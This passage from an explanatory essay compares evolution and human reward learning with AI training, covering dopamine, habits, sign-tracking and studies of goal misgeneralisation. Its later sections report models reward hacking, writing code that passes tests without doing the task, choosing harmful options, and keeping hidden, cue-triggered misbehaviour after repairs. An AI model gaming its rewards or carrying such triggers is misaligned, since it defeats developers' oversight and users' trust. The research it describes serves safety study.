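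Okasha has raised similar doubts about cases where genetic constraints lower fitness and cases where fitness depends on how common a trait is. Birch adds that the links would still hold if all evolution went in cycles, as it does in the bacteria, so they give no reason to expect organisms to improve steadily.

He accepts that some traits come close to the best available, and he recommends finding out what made this possible in each case, such as the pattern of mating or the supply of mutations. A biologist who treats a human motive as a product of maximisation would have to show that such conditions held while the motive evolved.

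### Genes that gain at the body's expense

An organism can be said to maximise its inclusive fitness only if its genes gain and lose together. Gardner similarly argues that a group of animals can have adaptations of its own only if there is no selection between its members. The Portuguese man-of-war meets this condition because it is a colony of genetically identical animals, but most groups do not. If we treat the body as a group of genes, it meets the condition only as long as none of them can spread at the others' expense.

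Usually none can, because a parent passes on each of its two copies of a gene half the time. A *gene drive* is a gene that gets into more than half of its carrier's offspring. Suppose such a gene reaches 90% of the offspring of anyone with one copy but reduces the number of those offspring by 20%. While the gene is rare, nearly all its carriers have a single copy, and in a population of constant size the number of copies grows each generation by a factor of:

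2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44

If the gene had a fair 50% chance of being passed on, the factor would be 0.8 and the gene would die out. Instead it spreads by 44% per generation, even though its carriers have fewer offspring. In the Price equation, the covariance between carrying the gene and having offspring is negative, but the second term, which was zero for the moths, is positive and large enough to outweigh it. This is why Grafen had to assume that every gene gets a fair chance.

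The carrier's other genes do worse, because they still reach only half of its offspring and it has fewer offspring. A variant elsewhere in the genome that blocks the drive can therefore spread. A commenter on Cannell's post expected such defences to evolve if they are easy enough to build, and Cannell pointed to known defences against transposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves to new places in the genome. *Genes in Conflict* (2006), by Austin Burt and Robert Trivers, is about genes that spread at the expense of the organisms carrying them.

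Genes can also conflict without any of them cheating. Mothers pass on the DNA in mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, but fathers generally don't. A mother's mitochondrial genes therefore generally can't spread through her sons, while most of her other genes can spread as well through a son as through a daughter. How many sons she should have depends on which of her genes you consider. Grafen avoids this problem by limiting Fisher's theorem to genes that follow the same rules of inheritance.

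Strictly speaking, then, an organism doesn't have a single evolutionary interest. This often makes little difference, because most genes in an animal reach the next generation by the same route and would all benefit from a trait such as sharper eyesight. But this shared interest depends on fair inheritance, which drives violate.

### Which kind of objective the theory supports

The theory best supports the idea of an objective as a local direction of change. Given the current genes and conditions, some variants have carriers who reproduce more, and those variants tend to spread if inheritance is fair. Frank compares this to gradient descent, which also calculates the effect of changing each part while holding the rest fixed. But programmers can keep measuring a network against the same objective function, whereas a gene's effect on fitness changes with its surroundings and with the spread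 of other genes. A local direction is enough to support the modest claim that selection can favour drives without producing minds that want what the drives were selected for.

The theory gives much less support to the idea that natural selection always maximises a fixed quantity. Average fitness can't be that quantity, because selection can lower it. Inclusive fitness is a better candidate, and organisms may come close to maximising it when effects are roughly additive, both copies of a gene are equally likely to be inherited, useful mutations occur and conditions stay the same for long enough. Whether these conditions held for a particular trait depends on its history.

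An objective can also describe what something is designed for, as when biologists say that an eye is for seeing. Gardner's defence of inclusive fitness is strongest in this sense, because such a description helps biologists predict what organisms will do and doesn't require any of them to be perfect. It describes what past selection built, so it can still be accurate when the organism's surroundings have changed and the design no longer increases its fitness.

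## What people learn to want from reward

Comparing AI training with learning within one lifetime avoids the dispute over what natural selection maximises, because it treats the brain's reward system as the trainer and a person's values as the result. Such learning is also much easier to study than evolution, since researchers can record from reward circuits while an animal learns, then change the reward and see what the animal still pursues.

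### Juice and dopamine

Dopamine is a chemical that certain nerve cells deep in the brain release to influence other cells. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. When a monkey unexpectedly got a drop of fruit juice, most of these neurons fired a short burst. In one task, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get the juice. After several days of training, the neurons fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice did not arrive, they fired less than normal exactly when it was due.

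Schultz and colleagues argue that the neurons signal a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. They take the formula from a method that computer scientists use to train programs:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, and V(t) is the animal's prediction of all the reward still to come. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The error, δ, is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse.

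Suppose the juice is worth 1 and arrives one step after the light, γ is 1, and the monkey can't tell when the light will come on. Each time the juice arrives, the monkey's prediction on seeing the light moves halfway towards the correct value:

| Trial | Prediction on seeing the light | Error at the light | Error when juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
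| Third | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After many trials, but no juice | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The error moves from the juice to the light, as the bursts did in the monkeys. The formula also explains why a rat that has learned that a light predicts food learns nothing about a sound that experimenters add later. The light already predicts all the food, so there is no error left to learn from.

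Schultz reports in *Dopamine reward prediction error coding* (2016) that most dopamine neurons in the midbrains of humans, monkeys and rodents signal reward prediction errors. This signal can also cause learning. When experimenters activated rats' dopamine neurons as a reward arrived, the rats sought the reward more eagerly when given the cue for it, and the effect lasted.

### What counts as the brain's reward function

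An engineer who trains a program with rewards writes the reward function and can look it up. Nobody can look up a brain's reward function, and it isn't obvious what they would look for. Dopamine neurons seem to signal δ, the error in predicting reward, rather than r, the reward itself. A creature that tried to maximise δ would gain nothing from regular meals, because a fully expected meal produces no error.

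In the formula, r is a given quantity. Schultz and colleagues call reward "an operational concept" for the positive value that a creature gives to an object, an action or a state of its own body. They say this value changes with the creature's condition and experience, so the same food can have a high value at noon and none an hour later.

A person's goals may also affect what rewards them. Experiments suggest that when people know a new picture means they have reached their goal, they can learn from it much as they learn from winning points. If so, the rewards that train a person depend partly on what earlier training has taught them, unlike in an AI whose developers fix the reward function in advance.

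Dopamine signals also differ between individuals. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* found that the signals in mice reflected the strategy each mouse was using at the time. Artificially changing the signals altered a mouse's behaviour, but not in the way that giving it water did. Anyone who claims that people do or don't pursue their reward therefore has to say whether "reward" means the food, the error signal, the pleasure or something else.

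### Snacks for people who are already full

A rat that presses a lever for food pellets may be trying to get the pellets, or it may press only because it has done so many times before. Researchers distinguish the two with *outcome devaluation*. After training, they make the pellets unattractive by letting the rat eat as many as it likes or by making it feel sick after eating them. They then return the rat to the lever, which now delivers nothing, so that it can't learn from new results. The rat was acting for the pellets if it now presses less, and has formed a habit if it keeps pressing. Rats generally press less after moderate training but keep pressing after very long training.

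A rat that presses a lever out of habit has no goal in pressing it, so it differs from a pseudo-aligned mesa-optimiser, which has adopted the wrong goal.

It has been surprisingly hard to produce the same shift in people. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five attempts:

| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
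| Press pedals to avoid electric shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Press pedals to avoid an unpleasant noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Press keys to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Press buttons for M&Ms or Fritos | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
| Press buttons for M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

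In the shock experiment, de Wit and colleagues disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told participants that this wrist was now safe. Responses to the warning for that wrist fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the other wrist. In the snack experiments, participants ate one of the two snacks until they wanted no more of it, and then pressed less for that snack than for the other. None of the five experiments showed that longer training made people reliably less sensitive to such changes. The two snack experiments were attempts to repeat a 31-participant study, the only published one to have found this effect in people.

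De Wit and colleagues don't conclude that people lack habits. Their participants kept responding to some extent for things they no longer wanted, most of all in the snack experiments. They also cite a field study in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. Three days may be too short to form a new habit, since people in a diary study took 66 days on average.

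Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, moved the experiment onto people's phones. Participants could open a game whenever they liked and dig for gold worth real money, but each visit cost them a little. On the third day for those with short training and the tenth for those with long training, the game announced that their warehouse was full, so any more gold they found that day would be worthless. Gera and colleagues estimated from a statistical model that visits then fell to about 12% of the previous day's level after short training, and to 23% and 28% in the two groups with long training.

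So longer training made people slower to give up, although visits fell steeply in every group. The evidence isn't entirely consistent, because a separate score that Gera and colleagues calculated for each participant was about the same after short and long training.

The tests are also disputed. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if a reward hasn't lost enough of its value, people who are still acting to get it can look as if they are acting out of habit. In the other standard test, responding starts to prevent the reward instead of producing it. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found that this test didn't reveal habits in people either.

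So far, people in these experiments seem to act mostly for results. But outcome devaluation can't show whether they want the snack or the pleasure of eating it. Someone who has just eaten a large bowl of M&Ms would get less pleasure from eating more, so they would stop pressing whether they wanted the M&Ms themselves or the pleasure.

### Rats that go for the lever

Some animals become attached to a signal that food is coming. In *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011) put rats in a cage where a lever appeared for eight seconds and food then arrived in a tray somewhere else. The rats didn't have to do anything to get the food. Some of them, called *sign-trackers*, ran to the lever and went to the tray only after the lever had gone. Others, called *goal-trackers*, went straight to the tray when the lever appeared.

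Flagel and colleagues used two lines of rats, selectively bred for twenty generations for how much they move around in a new place. One line reliably became sign-trackers and the other goal-trackers, and both learned at the same rate. Later, the rats could make the lever appear, without any food, by poking their noses into a hole. Sign-trackers worked harder for this than goal-trackers did.

The lever is a proxy, much like the red doors in Hubinger and colleagues' maze. It always came with the reward, and some of the rats came to want it. But the sign-trackers still collected their food afterwards, so they gained a new want without losing the original one. The two lines of rats had the same training but ended up wanting different things, so an observer who knew only the reward couldn't have predicted which line would want the lever.

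The experiment also complicates the account of dopamine as a prediction error. In sign-trackers, the dopamine response moved from the food to the lever during training, just as it had moved from juice to light in the monkeys. In goal-trackers, the response to food stayed just as strong, even though they had clearly learned that food followed the lever. Flagel and colleagues then gave rats a drug that blocks dopamine receptors during each of seven training sessions, and tested them without it in the eighth. The goal-trackers behaved as if they had trained without the drug, but the sign-trackers had not learned to approach the lever.

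They concluded that dopamine isn't a universal teaching signal. A later study, *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking*, found this conclusion slightly overstated, because blocking one type of dopamine receptor also impaired learning to goal-track. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a 2026 review, still takes the overall pattern as evidence that dopamine makes a cue attractive rather than only registering what it predicts.

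There are signs of a similar difference in people. Experimenters showed 129 men pictures that predicted wins or losses of up to €2, each followed by a picture of the money on the other side of the screen. They classed a third of the men as sign-trackers because their eyes stayed longer on pictures that predicted a win, and a third as goal-trackers because their eyes went to where the winnings would appear. Brain scans detected a reward prediction error in the sign-trackers but not in the goal-trackers. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from rats, because looking at a picture is not the same as wanting it, and because the men varied along a continuous range that the experimenters divided into thirds.

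It is unclear whether sign-trackers keep going to the lever when the food has lost its value. Several experiments suggest that they are less sensitive to this loss than goal-trackers, but *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* notes that more recent work contests this finding.

### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separates *wanting*, the motivation to get something, from *liking*, the pleasure of having it. Researchers can measure liking in rats by watching their faces and tongues as they taste sugar. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes experiments that mapped part of the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in motivation, by injecting an opioid drug at many points. In a "hotspot" of about one cubic millimetre, the drug tripled the rats' liking reactions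 to sugar. Elsewhere, it left liking unchanged or reduced it. But injections at every point made the rats eat two to eight times as much as usual.

So at some points, the drug made rats eat far more while their faces showed less enjoyment of sweetness. Dopamine also seems to affect wanting more than liking. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reports that raising dopamine makes animals work harder for food, but changing it doesn't reliably alter liking in animals or humans. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge describes the brain's liking circuits as small and fragile and its wanting circuits as large and robust. He suggests this may be why people have intense desires more often than intense pleasures.

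In another experiment, rats learned that a lever appeared just before a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. They found the taste disgusting and kept away from the lever. The experimenters then depleted the sodium in the rats' bodies and showed them the lever again. The rats jumped on it and gnawed it at once, although strong salt had always tasted disgusting to them.

This is hard to explain if wants come only from past rewards. The lever had never brought these rats anything good, yet they wanted it as soon as their bodies needed salt.

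### Byrnes's steering system

Steven Byrnes, whose story about the demigod Ev compared evolution to an AI's designer, explains the salt experiment by dividing the brain into two parts. Most of the brain, including the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and learns throughout life. A smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the innate drives and steers the learning. This smaller part has no concept of a lever or a friend, so the learning part has to supply predictions that the drives can respond to.

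In the salt experiment, a predictor in the learning part learns what usually comes before a salty taste, and becomes active whenever the rat sees the lever. The steering part responds to this prediction with aversion if the rat has plenty of sodium and with desire if it has too little. The rat doesn't need to taste salt again for its response to change, because it has already learned the prediction.

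Byrnes thinks human values develop in much the same way. When a girl considers visiting a friend, her brain predicts how the visit will feel. Her innate drives respond to that prediction, which makes the idea more or less appealing. Over the years she comes to value some people and activities, although her genes don't describe any of them.

Byrnes's account has a lot in common with Pope and Turner's shard theory. Both assume that the cortex learns nearly everything and that the innate circuits are fairly crude. They differ over how much the innate drives affect a person later in life. Shard theory explains a value mainly by the past rewards that strengthened it, and holds that an established value can lead a person to avoid experiences that would change it. Byrnes expects the drives to keep rewarding some thoughts and discouraging others throughout life, so they can undo childhood habits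 that no longer suit an adult. He cites twin and adoption studies, which generally find that growing up in the same home does little to make people's adult personalities more alike.

The two accounts suggest different priorities for developers who hope to train an AI in a similar way. If early rewards fix a learner's values, developers should worry most about what happens early in training and in what order. If drives keep reshaping values, developers need to design good drives, and Byrnes has worked a lot on understanding the drives behind human compassion. The salt experiment favours his account, but it concerns a basic bodily need, and nobody has shown that a value like honesty can appear or vanish so quickly when a drive changes.

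### Electrodes, drugs and blindness

Turner argues that if people really wanted reward, they would try to stimulate their own reward circuits. Neuroscientists know how to do this, and some could probably arrange it, but they don't.

The argument would be stronger if the procedure didn't involve drilling holes in the skull, which might deter even someone who wanted reward above everything else. Nearly everyone who turns down brain stimulation has also never felt it. The people and animals that have tried it provide better evidence. Schultz and colleagues mention that rats often choose pressing a bar that stimulates their dopamine pathways over food and sex.

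Only a few reports describe people electrically stimulating their own brains for reward, and they are old. In 1972 the American psychiatrist Robert Heath reported on a man who could stimulate electrodes in his brain by pressing a button. He pressed it up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session, and protested when the researchers disconnected him. Heath was trying to make the man, who was gay, heterosexual, which would be indefensible today. In 1986 doctors described a woman with an electrode they had implanted to treat chronic pain. She stimulated herself for most of the day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and got a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, but she soon demanded it back.

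These cases are consistent with Turner's account, in which stimulation strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it and so ought to produce a powerful desire to press the button. Berridge has also suggested that such electrodes may cause intense wanting without much pleasure. But the woman's case makes Turner's argument less reassuring, since people may keep their values partly because they never get access to such a button. Her other values survived well enough for her to ask for help, but they didn't stop her from pressing hers.

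Drugs act on the same circuits more crudely, and far more people have tried them. Cocaine and amphetamine work partly by prolonging dopamine's effects. In a national survey of Americans in the early 1990s, about 17% of those who had used cocaine and about 23% of those who had used heroin had become dependent on the drug at some point. Price, law and fear of the consequences help keep these figures down, but the figures are still hard to reconcile with the idea that people want reward above all else. Many dependent people also try to stop, which makes sense if they have conflicting wants.

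Addiction also shows that a strong enough reward can make people want something they would rather not want. The similar danger in AI is that a model may not pursue its reward at first, but start to after discovering a direct way to get it.

Turner also argues from the case of people blind from birth. They have never seen a smile, so any innate reward that depends on seeing one can't have shaped their values. Yet as far as Turner can tell, they care about others as much as anyone else does. He infers that human values can survive quite large changes to the reward system and don't simply track its signals.

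He doesn't cite measurements, though few people would dispute what he says about blind people. But a blind child still hears laughter and enjoys being held. If company remains about as rewarding as it is for other children, we should expect similar values even if values track reward very closely. Byrnes's account makes the same prediction, since innate drives could respond to a friend's laughter as well as to a smile. Blindness therefore suggests that losing one source of reward has little effect on values when other sources encourage the same thing. It would be more telling if a person got no reward from company through any sense and came to care about people anyway.

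### Taking away the reward and leaving the result

People sometimes pursue the thing that rewarded them, as when they press a button for popcorn. They can also become attached to things that only accompany a reward, and a few have pursued stimulation and badly neglected everything else. The idea that people have many separate wants fits all of this better than the idea that they want only reward, but this is partly because we can explain any behavior by adding another want to the list.

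A stricter test would be a new kind of devaluation experiment that removes the reward but keeps the result. Suppose volunteers enjoy earning money for a stranger who needs it. The experimenters tell them truthfully that a drug will take away all the pleasure of giving tomorrow, but that the stranger will still get the money. The volunteers then decide how much work to sign up for, before they have felt the drug's effects and could learn from them. People who want the stranger to have the money should sign up for as much as before, while people who want the pleasure should sign up for less. The experimenters would tell another group that they will still feel the pleasure but the stranger will get nothing.

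No existing drug is known to remove liking without making people too listless to want anything. Animals would be easier to work with, but they can't be told what will happen the next day.

A version of the salt experiment could help decide between Byrnes and shard theory. Researchers could raise rats together until each would reliably open a door to reach a companion, then switch off the innate circuits that make company rewarding, and offer the door again. If the rats value company because of past rewards, they should still open the door the first time and lose interest only gradually. If that value needs continuing support from innate drives, they should ignore the door straight away.

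## Whether trained AI systems acquire goals other than the one rewarded

Researchers have much more control over an AI system than over a human volunteer, whose pleasure in giving they can't switch off. They write the system's reward function, can train it dozens of times with small changes, and can test as many copies as they need. If the human case is a good guide to AI, some of these systems should end up pursuing something other than what they were rewarded for.

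Since 2021, researchers have produced many systems that seem to have acquired a goal other than the one rewarded, but the results can support different positions. Yudkowsky and Soares would take them as evidence that training underdetermines goals, meaning that many goals fit the same rewards. MacAskill and Pope would want to know whether developers can find and correct the fault, which evolution could not do. Others doubt that such systems have goals rather than just habits. The first two positions are partly compatible, since developers can change the training to settle a goal that the reward left open.

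### The moved coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they describe as the first demonstrations of a trained agent pursuing a goal other than the one rewarded. In their best-known experiment, an agent starts at the left of a video-game level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

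An agent running to the end of a level sometimes hits the coin by accident, so the number of coins it collects can overstate how much it pursues them. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent got the moved coin in about 59% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The trained agent could have collected slightly more coins because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

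The reward was correct in every training level, so this is good evidence that training does not fully determine which goal an agent learns. It is less clear that the agent had a goal of its own. The program consisted of an "actor", which chose the moves, and a "critic", which estimated how much reward was coming. The critic's estimates were high near the end wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was in view. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. If the agent had been trying to reach the wall, it should have stopped there, but it ran straight through all 114 times. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to predict high reward near the wall, so "the agent's goal" has no single meaning here.

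In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nobody had specified whether colour or shape mattered, and the training rewards were consistent with either.

Langosco and colleagues compare their agents to humans, and expect learners to pick up proxies that are simpler than the intended objective or that come up more often. They also cite earlier work showing that a learner with limited experience often earns more of the true reward by training on a proxy than by training on that reward directly. This finding resembles Cannell's defence of human drives as good engineering, and suggests that a proxy can help until the environment changes.

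Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in an agent that nobody had designed to fail. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. They then gave it a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following and scored lower than it would have by wandering at random, although it could observe that it was losing points.

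This agent didn't pursue the reward even when its observations showed that its behaviour was losing points. The result supports Turner's claim that reward shapes a system without becoming its target, and the more general claim that correct rewards can leave the wrong goal in place.

### How many revealing mazes are enough

Langosco and colleagues also tried to correct the agent by putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, and it became much better at going for the coin. This supports the view that developers can correct goals in ways that evolution could not, though the researchers already knew what was wrong.

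The remedy doesn't always work so easily. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a simulated mouse learned to head for the corner of its maze instead of the cheese, so they let the cheese appear anywhere within a small region around the corner. The mouse still used the corner as a guide, even though this no longer worked perfectly, and stopped only when the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few revealing cases may not be enough. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes, and reaching it is worth 1. An agent that always goes to the corner scores:

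0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

The best possible average is 1. Real training never finds the perfect agent, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best score, it may stop at the agent that ignores the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the share of revealing mazes is no larger than the allowed shortfall from the best score, some agent that pursues only the proxy will score well enough for training to stop. The theorem shows only that training can produce such an agent.

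They propose training on *regret* instead, which is the gap between the best possible reward in a maze and the reward the agent gets there:

regret = best possible reward − agent's reward

An adversary, another part of the training program, picks the mazes where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce it. The agent that runs to the corner has a regret of 1 in any maze where the cheese is elsewhere and within reach, so the adversary will keep choosing such mazes until the agent changes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest possible, its score on any mix of the mazes is within the same margin of the best possible. In theory, this objective therefore rules out goal misgeneralisation.

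They tested both kinds of training on a simulated mouse, varying the share of revealing mazes from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Ordinary training needed surprisingly many:

| Task | Proxy | Share needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Find cheese that is usually in a corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Find cheese that is usually on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Collect keys to open chests, with few keys in most mazes | Collect keys | About 10% |

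With regret-based training, 1% was enough in the corner task, and some versions needed less. The most advanced version worked in all three tasks at every share tested above zero. But it used the best possible reward in each maze, which developers won't know for most real tasks. When it estimated this reward from the agent's past scores instead, it did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. The agent rarely did well by chance in the revealing mazes, so the adversary underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

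These results support the view that developers can correct failures that evolution couldn't. Natural selection acted only on the environments where our ancestors lived, and nothing searched for environments in which their drives would fail. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can create situations that reveal a wrong goal and reward the right behaviour in them. Staging a believable chance for an AI to take control, the situation that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, would be much harder than building a maze with the cheese in the wrong place.

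### When the answer is always A

Unlike small game-playing agents, language models know about the world, so they might work out what their trainers want. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) tested this with an equivalent of the moved coin in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and rewarded models for choosing the right answer, which was always option A in training. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the right answers in random positions.

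Llama 3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, got 31% right after this training, compared with 82% without it, and chose A 94% of the time. The larger models in another family, Qwen2.5, hardly changed under the same rewards. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because a Qwen model slightly smaller than the Llama model was affected much less than it was. The rewards were therefore compatible with both solving the problem and choosing A, and which one a model learned depended partly on the model.

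Some models still solved the problems correctly but chose A. Another language model judged the answers of a Qwen model with three billion parameters. After biased training, it judged that the reasoning supported the right answer but the final choice was wrong in 66% of cases, compared with 6% after training with shuffled answers. A stricter check, based only on the last number in the reasoning, gave 19% after biased training and zero after shuffled training. The effect appeared in both checks, but its size is uncertain.

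Such a model's behaviour resembles that of a rat that keeps pressing a lever out of habit, so it would be odd to say that the model *wants* to choose A. The order of training may have encouraged this, because the models first learned to give a letter without reasoning and only later learned to reason before answering.

The habit also spread to other subjects, such as biology and logic, where one small Qwen model chose A on 72% to 80% of questions, compared with 24% to 32% after training with shuffled answers. Mishra and colleagues also gave the model a choice between a harmful act and honest work. It chose the harmful act 84% of the time when this was option A and never when it was option B. This was a single question asked repeatedly, but switching the options makes it clear that the model had not learned to favour harm. Someone who saw only the version with the harmful act as option A might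 have concluded that the model had acquired bad values.

Mishra and colleagues then tried to repair the models with 200 more steps of training on shuffled answers. The three-billion-parameter model recovered almost completely on maths. The smaller one did not, and in two of its three training runs it still chose A on about 84% of questions in other subjects. A developer who checked only the maths could have missed this remaining bias towards A.

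### Cheating with permission

In the experiments described so far, the reward was right but the training cases were too narrow. Developers also face *reward hacking*, in which a system earns rewards by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is calculated. For example, a model may write code that passes the tests without doing what the user asked. This begins as a failure of outer alignment, but it also raises the question of what else a model learns when it is rewarded for cheating.

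In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to cheat when trained with the company's production reinforcement learning methods. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the results. The models also began to misbehave in other ways, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Telling the models in the training prompts that cheating was acceptable reduced this broader misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using the technique to train its Claude models.

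MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that a model has already learned from human writing that cheating goes with being untrustworthy. If rewards then teach it to cheat, it also moves towards other untrustworthy traits. A model that has permission to cheat can do so without that association.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrate the general technique with a simple example. They trained a model on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and capital letters. Normally it would learn both habits. But when they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and removed it afterwards, the model answered in English and still often used capitals. They think the instruction made the Spanish unsurprising, so training put less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

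They also used the technique on examples of reward hacking and of code with hidden security flaws. Adding a line that told the model it was malicious greatly reduced its misbehaviour on unrelated questions after training. With the flawed code, a line describing the flaws also worked, but a similarly worded line that didn't mention them had no such effect, so the result depended on the line's meaning.

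The same answers taught different lessons depending on how the prompt described them, which is strong evidence that training underdetermines what a system learns. It is also evidence that developers can correct what a system learns by changing that description. Human evolution had no equivalent, since telling our ancestors that sugar was worth eating only because food was scarce would not have changed the taste they passed on.

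### Repairs that pass the usual tests

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether such repairs remove a problem or only hide it. They tried three: mixing bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and adding a prompt that makes the bad behaviour acceptable.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes containing poison and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user said they were bored on a road trip.

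A weaker effect remained after further training on good examples. Researchers trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers. When they asked it to format its answers like a piece of code, the rate of misaligned answers rose about tenfold, though only to 0.41%.

A prompt that permitted misbehavior during training could also trigger misbehavior on unrelated questions later. GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that called for them. When researchers reused that prompt in tests, 11.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, even though it had trained on its own answers. The rate was 21.6% when it had trained on another model's answers. In a similar experiment with a different model, including the written reasoning in the training data reduced the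 rate from about 6% to 3%.

These were small experiments in which models copied examples, and Anthropic's reinforcement learning may work differently. But MacDiarmid and colleagues found something similar when they tried to repair their cheating models with ordinary safety training. The misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

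So developers do have ways to correct a model, and these often reduce bad behaviour even when the trigger is present, but it is hard to know when they have succeeded. The fish recipes also fit badly with the idea that a model has one goal that training either corrects or doesn't. A model that is helpful about road trips and malicious about fishing trips seems to have learned at least two ways of behaving and a cue for switching between them.

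### Teaching the rules first

Another possible safeguard is to give a model good values before training it on a flawed reward. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow written rules that included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation, and then rewarded it for breaking those rules.

In one experiment, the rewards favoured answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. Halfway through, models with the earlier training gave harmful answers to 60% of new disguised requests, compared with 82% for the original model. By the end there was little difference, so the earlier training had slowed the change but not prevented it. A version trained without the rule against harm changed about as slowly.

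Khursheed and colleagues also rewarded cheating on programming tasks, and the models with the earlier training learned to cheat on them too. These models still cheated less than the original model on written tasks that looked quite unlike the programming ones, so some of the effect of the earlier training remained.

These models mostly learned what they were rewarded for, unlike humans, who don't pursue the fitness that evolution selected for. This is encouraging for developers who can reward the right things, but it also means that a mistake in the rewards can override values they instilled earlier. The models hadn't simply lost their earlier rules, which still affected their reasoning. In 92% of the harmful answers, the models with the earlier training argued that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model.

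Developers can also limit how training changes a model. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's parameters drift in unusual directions when it starts to exploit shortcuts. Restricting the changes to directions taken from training without such shortcuts delayed the cheating on maths tasks, though it did not necessarily prevent it, and preserved more of the model's ability. Evolution has no obvious counterpart to this means of correction either.

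### Networks that plan

None of these experiments shows that a system searches for ways to achieve a goal. Langosco and colleagues state that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation. An agent could run past a coin because it has learned a rule for moving right, without comparing any plans. Hubinger and colleagues' theory is about systems that compare options, so it matters whether training ever produces them.

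The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, so thinking ahead helps. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network that had learned the game from rewards. Inside it they found a representation of a plan that let them predict the network's actions about 50 steps ahead and that causally influenced those actions.

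The plan also became longer and better during the first few steps of a puzzle. At the start, the network sometimes moved in circles, which gave it extra time to compute, and training had rewarded it for doing so. The researchers also extended the network to much larger puzzles than those it had trained on. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how planning works inside a Sokoban network.

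This makes it hard to argue that trained networks contain only fixed responses. Planning that improves with extra time is close to what Hubinger and colleagues mean by search, and no one programmed it. But their definition of an optimizer also requires the system to score its options by an objective represented inside it, and finding a plan in a network doesn't show that it has such an objective.

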